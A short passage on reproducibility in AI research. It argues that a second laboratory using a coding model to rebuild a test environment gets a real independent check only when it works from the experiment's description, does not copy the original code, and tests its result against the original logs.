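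Coding models also make it easier to rebuild a test environment, which is the best protection against an error in a shared platform. But two laboratories that give the same model the same instructions may get programs with the same mistake. To make the rebuild a real check, the second laboratory should work from the description of the experiment, without copying the original code, and test the result against the original logs.
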